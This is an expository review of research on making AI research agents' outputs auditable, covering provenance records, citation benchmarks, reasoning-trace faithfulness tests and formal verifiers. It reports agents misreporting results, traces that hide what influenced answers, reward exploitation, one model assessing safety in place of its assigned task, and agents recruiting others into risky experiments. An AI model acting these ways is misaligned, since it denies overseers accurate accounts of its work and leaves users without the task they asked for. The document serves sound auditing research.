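Deep research agents search the web or the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that such reports are now easy to produce and hard to check. In one of their examples, an agent called The AI Scientist reported that it had made training more efficient, but its own experiments showed higher accuracy with 23% more computation and 18% more running time. The logs included these measurements but not why the agent interpreted them as an efficiency gain.

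They propose a graph that records the reasoning as well as the sources. It has nodes for sources, reasoning steps and final claims. Each reasoning node is labelled as deduction, induction or synthesis and identifies the model that produced it. The links between nodes can mean "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and each "supports" link has a strength from 0 to 1. They also define four measures:

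```
coverage     = claims with a complete path to sources / all claims
soundness    = citations whose source entails the claim / all citations
transparency = conflicts between sources that are reported / all conflicts
effort       = average minutes an expert needs to check a claim
```

The transparency score is useful because neither ordinary citations nor PROV records require a system to report sources that disagree. Measuring effort is also useful, because a record linking one claim to 600 relationships might receive a perfect coverage score but could take an expert days to check.

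The soundness score handles inferred claims poorly because it tests each source separately. In the Ford example, none of the three statements alone entails that an American directed Firth's winning performance, so the unsound answer correctly scores 0 out of 3. The sound answer also scores 0 out of 3, because no single statement entails that a Best Actor winner has worked with an American. Both answers have full coverage, so the measures can't distinguish them. The strengths of the links between reasoning steps could, if someone assigned them correctly.

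Testing the sources together fixes this. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, allows its citation-checking model to combine several pieces of evidence but not to infer missing premises. Under that rule, the sound answer passes because the three statements together entail it, while the unsound answer fails because it needs a missing premise about who directed the winning performance. "Only three American directors" should also fail unless a source establishes that the list is complete.

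### How often research reports lack support

Results depend on whether researchers check the citations in a report or all the claims that need a citation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI Deep Research and 94% by Claude with search. A report can score well on this measure while leaving many claims uncited. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark based on real requests from users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of claims in investment research could not be verified from their citations. One report gave February 2024 as the end of a British competition investigation, but the government page it cited gave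 the date as 3 November.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured citation recall in the three open-source systems that ranked highest on a leading benchmark in May 2026. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. In each system, several agents search, take notes and pass them on, and an "orchestrator" puts together the final report. The researchers traced each failure to the agent that caused it.

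| System | Citation recall | Share of traced errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

A hallucination here is a sentence that the agent's inputs, taken together, don't fully support. The other errors are faulty or missing citations for sentences that the inputs do support. If the traced errors are typical of all failures, about 13% of AI-Q's sentences that needed a citation were hallucinations, compared with 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent did slightly better than AI-Q even though its citation recall was half as high. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes instead of the source documents, which makes a claim hard to check but doesn't make it unsupported.

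The hallucination label covers both inventions and bad inferences. Hirsch and colleagues found that TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Inferring "directed the winning performance" from "worked with" would get the same label, and so would a cautious generalisation that a reader might accept. The labels are also imperfect. A model assigned them, and its labels matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences.

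Many errors again arose when agents combined documents. When MS-Agent's searcher summarised one document at a time, 0.9% of the sampled sentences had a mistake. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a search together, and 62% of the sampled sentences had one. The two systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. Later agents can also pass errors on without adding any. In one chain, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator repeated it faithfully. A check that compared the report only with the orchestrator's notes would have missed the error.

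Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and in the other, they gave it source excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% without lowering report quality. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so part of the improvement could be chance.

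## Whether logging the model's reasoning closes the gap

Hirsch and colleagues could trace an invented claim back to the searcher because they had the notes each agent passed to the next. A developer could keep similar records for every run by logging each prompt, tool call, retrieved item and reasoning step as a PROV entity or activity. A reviewer of the Ford answer would then have the three accurate citations and also the text in which the model went from "worked with" to "directed the winning performance".

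How much such a log can prove depends on who or what produced each part of it. Software can observe that an agent requested a graph statement, but the log's only evidence of why the agent drew a conclusion from that statement is what the model wrote.

### What PROV-AGENT records

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, and a program scores each setting. An agent that uses GPT-4o then chooses a setting based on the scores, its earlier decisions and guidance from users. A bad choice can affect every later layer, so the engineers need to be able to trace its cause.

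Suppose an agent answering the directors question runs a tool that asks a model which candidates are American. In simplified form, with an invented prefix `pa` for the types that PROV-AGENT adds, the record is:

```
activity(ex:filter, -, -, [prov:type='pa:AgentTool'])         // 1
activity(ex:call, -, -, [prov:type='pa:AIModelInvocation'])   // 2
entity(ex:prompt, [prov:type='pa:Prompt'])                    // 3
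entity(ex:model, [prov:type='pa:AIModel'])                    // 4
entity(ex:response, [prov:type='pa:ResponseData'])            // 5
used(ex:call, ex:prompt, -)                                   // 6
used(ex:call, ex:model, -)                                    // 7
wasGeneratedBy(ex:response, ex:call, -)                       // 8
wasAttributedTo(ex:response, ex:agent)                        // 9
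wasInformedBy(ex:filter, ex:call)                             // 10
wasAssociatedWith(ex:filter, ex:agent, -)                     // 11
```

The full record also includes the prompt and response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Line 10 uses `wasInformedBy`, PROV's relation for an activity that used something another activity produced. The program Flowcept writes all this automatically once the developer has marked the tool's code and routed its model calls through a wrapper. A call that bypasses the wrapper would be missing from the record.

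PROV-AGENT treats the whole model call as one activity, with a prompt as input and a response as output. One of Souza and colleagues' five example queries is for a decision, the options available and "the reasoning behind the decision". The reviewer gets the model's response as the reasoning. Any explanation in it is the model's own, and there is none to retrieve if the response contains only the chosen setting.

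Another query traces how a decision influenced later activities by following the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links forward. Each decision is an input to the next, so for layer 10 of a 1,000-layer print the query would return all 990 later decisions. The engineers would know which decisions the error could have affected, but not which would have been different without it.

The two queries about errors start from a decision that someone has already identified as faulty, so they help explain errors rather than detect them. Souza and colleagues ran their examples on a workflow that imitates the printer's because the live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often the record revealed the cause of a fault.

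### Comparing a run with a planned process

In a May 2026 workshop paper, *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, Aryan and Ekaputra criticised PROV-AGENT for not tying its records to an executable process model, a flowchart that software can run. Their own coding agent follows a flowchart with stages for running tests, analysing errors, applying a fix and verifying it. The log labels each event with its stage and, if a rule blocks an action, identifies the rule. In their example, the log lists a shell command as blocked, with the reason "policy: no network commands".

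For the directors question, a flowchart could require the agent to look up every candidate's nationality before answering, and a program could then flag any run that skipped the lookup for Tom Hooper. A PROV-AGENT record of the same run would also lack the lookup, but a reviewer would notice only if they knew it was required.

There is little evidence for the criticism so far. Aryan and Ekaputra's own comparison table rates PROV-AGENT's process grounding as "partial" rather than absent. They ran their agent 15 times on one small repair task and measured the speed of the agent and its explanation queries, which typically took 13 to 31 milliseconds. They have not yet tested whether the queries reconstruct a run accurately or help developers find faults.

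Their "causal chain" also consists of a `wasInformedBy` link from each action to the one before it. In the example, the blocked command has a link to the preceding test run, whether or not the test results led the agent to try the command. For this reason, Wang and colleagues deliberately record the order of events in timestamps rather than in their provenance relations.

### What observed events can establish

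Wang and colleagues classify the links in a provenance record by origin. Software writes an "instrumented" link as the event happens. A person or a model adds an "inferred" link later by judging the record. A "declared" link is the agent's own report. The table shows these categories for a run in which the agent says that Hooper is American.

| Item in the log | Origin | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
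| A request to the graph for Hooper's films | Instrumented | The agent made the request |
| The text of the prompt | Instrumented | The model received this text |
| "The retrieved statements do not support the claim" | Inferred | A reviewer or a second model reached this verdict |
| "I checked the graph, and Hooper is American" | Declared | The model wrote this sentence |

Instrumented links give the strongest evidence when a fact is missing from the log. If neither the prompts nor the graph's query results contain Hooper's nationality, the model cannot have taken it from the graph during that run, provided the log is complete and unaltered. The same check exposes a post-rationalised citation, such as the one for Steven Spielberg's nationality. If the nationality appears in a prompt, the log shows only that the model could have used it.

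A log can also contain problems that the model leaves out of its report. If an agent tries to open a missing file and doesn't mention this in its answer, the tool log would still contain the failed attempt. Likewise, if an agent looks up a director's nationality, gets an empty result and answers from memory, the reviewer can find the empty result in the log.

Some developers want to extend logging to ordinary conversations with AI. In *LLMography*, Bousmah (2026) had a model score how auditable the records of 19 engineering students' conversations were. Conversations that included command logs, file inspections and compilation checks generally scored higher. The sample is small and the scores are a model's estimates, but the pattern makes sense because a reviewer can check a compilation result without relying on anyone's description of it.

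### The model's account of its reasoning

A reasoning trace is text a model generates before its answer. The line `wasGeneratedBy(ex:trace, ex:call, -)` establishes that the model wrote it. The log doesn't justify adding `wasDerivedFrom(ex:answer, ex:trace)`, because it establishes only that the trace, like a statement in the prompt, could have affected the answer. The model might have given the same answer after a different trace or none at all. Wang and colleagues therefore treat any link that someone finds in a trace as declared, like a citation the model generates.

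The way developers train models is a reason for caution about logged reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes an early method, STaR, in which a model generates many traces and developers train it on those that end in the right answer. The rewards used to train later reasoning models also depend largely on correct final answers. Training can therefore reinforce a trace that contains a faulty step or omits what actually determined the answer, as long as the answer is correct.

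If a trace describes an event, an auditor can check it against the log. When a model writes "I checked the graph" and the log contains no request to the graph, a simple program can flag the contradiction. But a sentence such as "his nationality convinced me that he qualifies" doesn't describe an event that the software could have logged, so researchers have to run experiments to test it.

### Experiments with hints

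In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested whether models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, where a hint changed the answer, checked whether the trace mentioned the hint.

In an invented example, a user asks whether Hooper is American or British and adds, "I think he's American." The model answers "British" without that remark and "American" with it. Its trace for "American" contains Hooper's Hollywood films and Academy Award but not the user's opinion. A log would preserve this trace perfectly, but a reviewer who believed it would be wrong about why the model gave that answer.

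*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs in total. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, 29% of the runs with a hint. The table shows how often the traces acknowledged that influence, along with the 2025 figures as Young reports them.

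| Model | Test | Influenced answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of the 12) | Young, 2026 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of the 12) | Young, 2026 | 89.9% |

Summaries of the 2025 results vary. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the disclosure rate at well under 20%, perhaps because the rate was that low for many individual kinds of hint.

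DeepSeek's newer model did much better than DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that developers can improve results, but some of the difference may come from the scoring. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

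Even in the best result in the table, the trace doesn't acknowledge the hint for one in ten of the answers the hint influenced, and a reviewer can't tell which ones. A trace that does acknowledge the hint also passes the test even if the rest of it is inaccurate.

Young's results support keeping the traces. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches tend to overcount, and 87.5% is close to the rate of the best single model in the main test, but a reviewer who saw only the answers would still miss many acknowledgements.

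In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young summarises, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones across 445 logic puzzles. This is the most worrying result for an audit of sources, because a correct graph statement in the prompt is more like a helpful hint. If the pattern carries over, a trace could omit a statement precisely when the model made good use of it, and an auditor who relied on the trace would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't needed the graph.

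### Traces that leave out or follow the decision

Other experiments examine the sources that models are supposed to use. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) classified three models' reasoning traces in cases where sources conflicted. GPT-4o, now an old model, most often failed by overriding the sources without any mention of it in its traces, which did include discussion of the documents' structure.

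Claude Sonnet more often assessed safety instead of doing the task, which was to stay faithful to the sources. Such a trace looks responsible, and a reviewer who has only the trace can't tell that the model has changed the task. A PROV-AGENT record would help here because it also contains the prompt with the original instruction. When a model explicitly reasoned towards staying faithful to the sources, it almost always did.

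A model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. It estimated from each model's internal state when the model had settled on an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled. In the directors example, a model might settle by its second sentence on including Hooper, then write ten more sentences that appear to weigh the question. A log with a separate PROV activity for each sentence would make the decision look more gradual than it was.

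The study measured when a model settles on an answer, not everything the model computed, and it tested only models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Its results are still a reason not to assume that a model reached its conclusion in the order its trace shows.

### Search agents that ignore their results

Hints are artificial, but in *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary searches by agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. They checked whether each agent's searches followed from its reasoning, whether its reasoning took account of what it had just retrieved, and whether its final answer appeared in its last piece of reasoning. In the table, a judging model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the first two scores, and the third comes from comparing strings. All the agents have 7 billion parameters, and the questions are from HotpotQA.

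| Agent | Correct answers | Searches follow from reasoning | Reasoning takes account of results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, with an extra reward for correct formatting | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The searches mostly matched the reasoning, except in DeSA. The larger problem was how the models used the results. Search-R1's reasoning took proper account of the retrieved text only 56.4% of the time. The version with the formatting reward was slightly more accurate, but it often searched again without discussing the results, and it tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. A log of the searches, results and reasoning would show these problems, which can't be seen in an accuracy score.

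Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a method called VERITAS, which adds small rewards for reasoning that takes account of the search results and for answers that appear in the reasoning. With only the first reward, the reasoning score rose from 60.8% to 69.7% on average across seven benchmarks, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The reasoning score improved unevenly, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%.

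The same model gave the reward during training and the scores afterwards, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning what that model accepts. When Zhou and colleagues applied the reward from the start instead of phasing it in, the reasoning score reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the reward.

These scores also measure whether texts agree, not whether one caused another. An agent would get full marks for retrieving a page about Spielberg and writing "the page states that he is American", even if it would have given the same answer without the page. A low score is more informative, because reasoning that contradicts or ignores the retrieved text is a visible fault whatever caused the answer.

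### When a model needs the written steps

Defenders of reasoning traces can object that hint experiments are an unfair test, because a model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to copy a suggested answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx observing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

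Several researchers have tested this idea by altering the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors into a model's reasoning and measuring the effect on what the model writes next. As its title indicates, the causal role of the trace depends on the task's difficulty. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* summarises another experiment, in which traces influenced answers more when problems required more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically for reasoning. The answers of larger models without that training tended not to depend on their traces.

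This is good evidence that some traces help produce the answer. Suppose a user asks how many American directors have worked with any of the 97 Best Actor winners. A model would struggle to count them without writing a list, so the list in its trace probably determines the total. A developer could test this by deleting one name from the list, letting the model continue, and checking whether the total falls by one.

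But each entry on the list depends on a much easier step. The model can recall that Spielberg is American without writing anything down, and it doesn't have to record whether the nationality came from the graph or from memory. The trace would therefore be a reliable guide to the counting, but the log of graph requests is still better evidence of where the facts came from.

Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that text in reasoning models' traces influences their outputs, but the models don't acknowledge that influence. An auditor who asks a model about an old answer gets only another declared account to compare with the first.

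Incomplete traces can still help investigators. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2026 investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which read the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents and reported that they coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments. A trace in which an agent plans something it shouldn't do is a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

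Causal experiments also cannot show that the reasoning is sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. In the unsound answer about Tom Ford, the model may have reached its conclusion through the steps it wrote down. If a researcher deleted the faulty step and the answer changed, the trace would pass the test for faithfulness even though its argument is invalid.

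## Making the model's inferences checkable

A log of the unsound answer about Tom Ford would preserve the jump from "worked with" to "directed the winning performance", but a reviewer would have to spot the jump unaided. To audit an inference, a reviewer needs three things that PROV does not require: the premises, the rule that leads from them to the conclusion (also called a warrant), and the result of a check, with the name of whoever made it. For the faulty step, the record could look like this:

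```
conclusion  Tom Ford directed Colin Firth's winning performance
premises    Firth won Best Actor (ex:f)
            Firth has worked with Ford (ex:w)
rule        Anyone who has worked with a Best Actor winner
            directed the winning performance
check       Rejected by a reviewer: Tom Hooper directed
            The King's Speech
```

### The Proof Markup Language

Researchers had a vocabulary for such records before PROV existed. In *A Proof Markup Language for Semantic Web Services*, Pinheiro da Silva, McGuinness and Fikes designed the Proof Markup Language (PML) to let programs justify their conclusions to other programs that had no reason to trust them. A conclusion in PML can have any number of inference steps, each a separate justification for it. A conclusion with no steps is a goal not yet proved. Each step lists exactly one rule, its premises, the program that performed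 it and the time it was performed.

PML has three special rules for steps that don't follow an ordinary rule of logic. `DirectAssertion` means a source stated the conclusion, `Assumption` means the program assumed it, and `UnregisteredRule` means the program derived it by an undocumented rule.

Suppose an agent recalls that Tom Hooper is American without looking it up. An accurate PML record would label this as an assumption, and any proof that relies on an assumption stays conditional on it unless a later step removes the condition. The record would therefore show that Hooper belongs in the answer only if he is American. PROV has no way to carry a condition from one derivation to the next.

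PML also has a test that depends on what a claim states. A step is well formed if its premises and conclusion fit the patterns in its rule, it has the right number of premises, and it lists a source if and only if it is a direct assertion. For example, a step might use the rule "if X won Best Actor and X has worked with Y, then Y has worked with a Best Actor winner". If someone changes the conclusion about Hooper to "has never worked with a Best Actor winner", it no longer fits the pattern and the step fails the test, whereas the same change left the PROV record valid.

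But the test only checks whether a step matches its rule, so a step can pass even if the rule is bad. The Ford step is well formed if someone registers the rule in the record above. A developer could also label the step `UnregisteredRule`, which has no patterns to match. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues included this label so that systems could record proof-like structures even when their reasoning was undocumented. Most steps in a language model's free-form reasoning would probably need this label.

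In *Provenance Markup Language (PML 3.0)*, Lebo, McCusker and colleagues later rebuilt PML as an extension of PROV-O. Their `antecedent` relation links an activity to an entity that it used and from which its results derive. This separates the premises of a step from everything else in the model's prompt, although someone still has to decide which parts of the prompt were premises.

### Relations that compare content

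PML was designed for programs that apply known rules. Wang and colleagues instead start from the records of AI agents and define nine relations between the items and steps in a run. Three come from PROV, four are stricter versions of PROV relations, and two are new.

| PROV relation | Relation in the scheme | Meaning in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | Use | The software supplied this item to this step |
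| `wasGeneratedBy` | Generate | This step produced this item |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | Derive | This item's content is a transformation of that item's content |
| `used`, made stricter | Depend-on | The step would have gone differently without this item |
| `wasInformedBy`, made stricter | Trigger | The step would not have happened at all without this |
| `wasInvalidatedBy`, made stricter | Invalidate | Nobody may rely on this item any longer, though its record remains |
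| `wasRevisionOf`, made stricter | Update | This version replaces an older one in the same place |
| None | Support | This item's content gives good reason to accept that claim |
| None | Contradict | The contents of these two items cannot both be true |

Wang and colleagues list Derive as keeping its PROV meaning, but they treat it as transitive, which PROV does not. The two relations may therefore not be interchangeable when a developer exports these links to a PROV system.

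PROV has no counterpart to Support and Contradict because it never compares the content of two items. A reader decides whether a source supports a claim by assuming the source's content is true and judging whether it makes the claim credible enough. The threshold for "credible enough" has to be set in advance, or two reviewers will apply different standards.

The scheme records this support separately from influence. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that Hooper is American because he won an Academy Award. The record then has a Use link, and also a Depend-on link if removing the award changes the answer, but no Support link. For Steven Spielberg's nationality, which the agent recalled, the record can have a Support link from the graph's statement but no Use or Depend-on link.

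Each link also carries its origin: instrumented, inferred or declared. Use and Generate are always instrumented, and Depend-on is always inferred. Support is either inferred by a reviewer or declared by the model, for example in a citation. If a record keeps both kinds of Support link, a program can compare them:

```
citation error   = the model declared support, but the reviewer found none
attribution gap  = the reviewer found support, but the model did not cite it
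```

The scheme can also produce a view of only the evidence, without Use, Depend-on and the other process links. This view includes a "support candidate" wherever content could have passed from a source to a claim but nobody has judged whether it supports the claim. The label is useful for most links in today's GraphRAG systems. An auditor can treat the candidates as a list of judgments still to make.

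Like Rasheed and colleagues' soundness score, the scheme handles inferred claims poorly, because each Support link connects one item to one claim. A PML inference step handles them better because it groups the premises and names the rule. A developer could combine the two by storing each inference as a PML step and giving its check an origin from the newer scheme. The scheme is largely untested, and Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 benchmarks and datasets without finding one that evaluates a complete chain of such links.

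### Asking another model to check each step

The cheapest check is to give a second model the premises and the conclusion and ask whether one follows from the other. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, have the second model do this while the answer is still under construction:

1. The answering model writes one reasoning step in the form of a triple, such as (Colin Firth, workedWith, Tom Ford).
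2. A separate verifier checks whether the step connects to the earlier ones, whether the passages mention its entities and relation, and whether it has the relation right.
3. If the step passes, the answering model continues. If not, the verifier explains the error and suggests a correction, and the answering model tries again, up to three times.

The verifier is a small model with 8 billion parameters, which Kwon and colleagues trained on correct chains of reasoning and on copies with deliberate errors. They tested it on questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 3,000 questions for each of the five smaller models and on 300 for each of the other two.

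| Answering model | No check | The model checks itself | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.0 | 82.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Asking a model to check its own steps lowered the average in every row, although it helped one of the five smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a record if the same model wrote and checked the steps. The gains for the two stronger models were about ten more correct answers each, and on MuSiQue alone GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse with the verifier than without it.

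These figures measure whether the answers are correct, but an auditor needs to know whether the verdicts on individual steps are correct. The number of unsupported claims that VeriTrail missed is a reason for caution about those verdicts. Kwon and colleagues also removed 3% to 14% of the questions before testing because they could not find a fully documented path to the answer, and real users will ask such questions.

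The verifier should catch the error in the Ford answer. The passages mention both Ford and Firth but don't state that Ford directed the winning performance, and the verifier's training data includes errors that pair the right names with the wrong relation. It should also catch "Hooper is American" if a passage calls him British. If the passages omit his nationality, a version of the verifier can report that evidence is missing and write a search query for it. When the researchers removed one necessary passage from each question, accuracy was 44.9% without a search and 85.8% after searching with the verifier's queries.

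The method helps less with claims that don't break down into stated facts. For example, "Only three American directors have worked with Firth" has no triple that a passage could confirm. Kwon and colleagues also saw cases in which the answering model repeated an error that the verifier had correctly diagnosed.

### Translating the reasoning into logic

A model that judges an inference can be wrong for the same reasons as the model that made it. A solver, which is a conventional program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, avoids this problem. If the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false, the conclusion follows.

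The reasoning has to be in a formal language first. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use a language model for that and the solver Z3 for the checking:

1. The model translates a reasoning step into a formula.
2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts the earlier ones. If it does, the step fails.
3. If the formula follows from the earlier ones, the step passes.
4. If neither is the case, the model looks for premises that would close the gap, in the question, the source document or common sense, and labels each with its origin.
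5. The solver tries again with the new premises. If the step still doesn't follow, the system records it as ungrounded.

As an option, another model then judges whether the source contains each premise, or whether a common-sense premise is acceptable.

The relevant part of the Ford answer could become:

```
Winner(firth)
WorkedWith(firth, ford)
DirectedWinningRole(ford, firth)
```

The solver can easily construct a case in which the first two lines are true and the third is false, so the third doesn't follow. The model then has to find a missing premise, and might propose this one:

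```
for all x, y:
  if Winner(y) and WorkedWith(y, x), then DirectedWinningRole(x, y)
```

With that line added, the solver proves the step. The proof is correct, but it doesn't justify accepting the answer. The procedure has turned an unstated assumption into a written premise that a reader or a judging model can reject.

The solver can also find no contradiction where a reader would expect one. The statement that Hooper is British does not contradict "Hooper is American", because people can have two nationalities. The solver would find a contradiction only if another premise stated that the graph lists all of Hooper's nationalities. Without that premise, the claim that Hooper is American is only ungrounded, and the model may add a premise to support it, such as "winners of American prizes are American".

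Feng and colleagues tested the method on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The last column is calculated from their published figures.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers where it passed | Correct answers where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial logic problems) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

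On logic problems, a pass was strong evidence that the answer was correct. In biomedicine, a pass raised the chance of a correct answer only from 80% to 84%, which hardly justifies the check if the user only wants correct answers. An auditor may still value a pass because it comes with a list of premises to inspect. Those premises do need to be inspected, since a judging model found only 83.9% of the common-sense premises in the tax questions acceptable.

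Developers can send the problems the solver finds back to the model and have it revise its reasoning. On ProofWriter this raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. The log should keep the original reasoning as well as the revision, because the revision justifies the answer after the fact and may not describe how the model first reached it.

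### Whether the formula means what the sentence means

A proof applies to the formula, which may not match the question the user asked in English. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that a formal statement can be well formed and provable but still wrong, because it doesn't express what its author meant.

Researchers have measured this most carefully in mathematics, where models translate theorems into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of one agent's translations compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as properly formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning. Across eight systems, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. Letting the agent read Lean's error messages improved both measures more than any other tool did, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

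Newer models seem to make fewer of these errors. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, and a review attributed only 4 of those rejections to translation mistakes. Most of the other rejections were presumably false alarms, so for strong translators the judge may now be the weaker part of the system. In an independent audit, the judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time.

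A translation error in the directors question would look familiar. If the formal version omits nationality, a solver can prove that Hooper satisfies it, just as a database returned him for the query that never checked nationality. Researchers have several ways to look for such errors:

- Translate the formula back into English and compare it with the question. *FOL-Proof* (2026) lists several systems that do this, usually with a model or a similarity score making the comparison. "Directors who have worked with a Best Actor winner" is close enough to the original wording that a lenient score might accept it.
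- Derive test cases from the question and check how the formula handles them, as *The Faithfulness Gap* proposes. "A British director who has worked with a winner does not qualify" is such a case, and the faulty formula fails it. When the researchers used scores from their tests to guide a translating model, translations that drifted from the original meaning fell by 47%.
- Translate the question several times and have a solver compare the results. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use disagreement between translations as a sign that the sentence is ambiguous. Their material is safety requirements for dialysis machines, but "American director" is ambiguous as well, since it could refer to citizenship, birthplace or career. If every translation omits nationality, however, they will all agree.
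- Derive the sentence's possible meanings with fixed grammatical rules instead of a model, then use a solver to test whether the formula is equivalent to one of them. This is the approach in *FOL-Proof*, which keeps language models out of the final verdict.

*FOL-Proof* describes earlier work that tests whether the meaning of a question entails the meaning of a SPARQL query that a model wrote for it. That test alone would pass the faulty query, which has no nationality condition, because every American director who has worked with a winner is a director who has worked with a winner. The query would fail the reverse test, which checks whether the query entails the question, so it is safer to require equivalence, meaning entailment in both directions.

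According to *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), people who know both the subject and the formal language are still the most reliable judges of a translation, but they can't check translations in large numbers. Comparing each translation with an expert's reference version is faster, but it rejects correct translations that are phrased differently from the reference.

Even a perfect translation doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. If the extraction software wrongly wrote (Tom Hooper, nationality, American) into the graph, a solver can use that statement to prove that Hooper belongs in the answer. To catch the error, the auditor has to check the passage from which the software extracted the statement.

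### Argument graphs that a person approves

Some decisions depend on rules and evidence that an organisation has to defend in public, such as whether someone qualifies for a state benefit. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, adapts a method from safety engineering, where companies submit a structured argument that, for example, a braking system is safe. A model drafts the argument as a graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. A conventional program then admits the draft to the official record only if it passes five tests:

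1. Every claim links to at least one piece of evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve.
2. All the evidence comes from sources that the organisation has authorised.
3. The argument includes every sub-claim that the organisation's rules require for that type of decision.
4. No two claims conflict unless the graph represents the conflict openly.
5. Every part that a model wrote has a PROV record of the model version, the prompt template, the retrieved material and any human edits.

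If a draft fails, the program lists the violations, and the model or a person repairs it.

The third test would help with the directors question. If the rules require an award, a collaboration and a nationality for each name, an argument that omits nationality can't enter the record. That addresses the most troubling error in the database answers, although someone has to write the requirements correctly first. If the argument includes "Hooper is American" without a source, the first test sends the claim to a person, who can look it up.

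The Ford answer could pass the tests. Its faulty claim, that Ford directed the winning performance, can link to the statement that Firth has worked with Ford, which is real evidence from an authorised source. The first test counts evidence links without comparing their content with the claim. The fourth test finds no conflict unless the graph records who directed *The King's Speech*. If it doesn't, only a specific requirement to identify the film and its director would stop the argument.

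Moghaddam concludes that unsupported claims can't enter the record without review, but the tests guarantee this only for claims with no evidence link at all. They may even reward the wrong behaviour, because declaring an assumption triggers a human review, which a model can avoid by attaching a loosely related document instead. An entailment check on each link would reduce this problem, but it would again rely on a model's fallible judgment.

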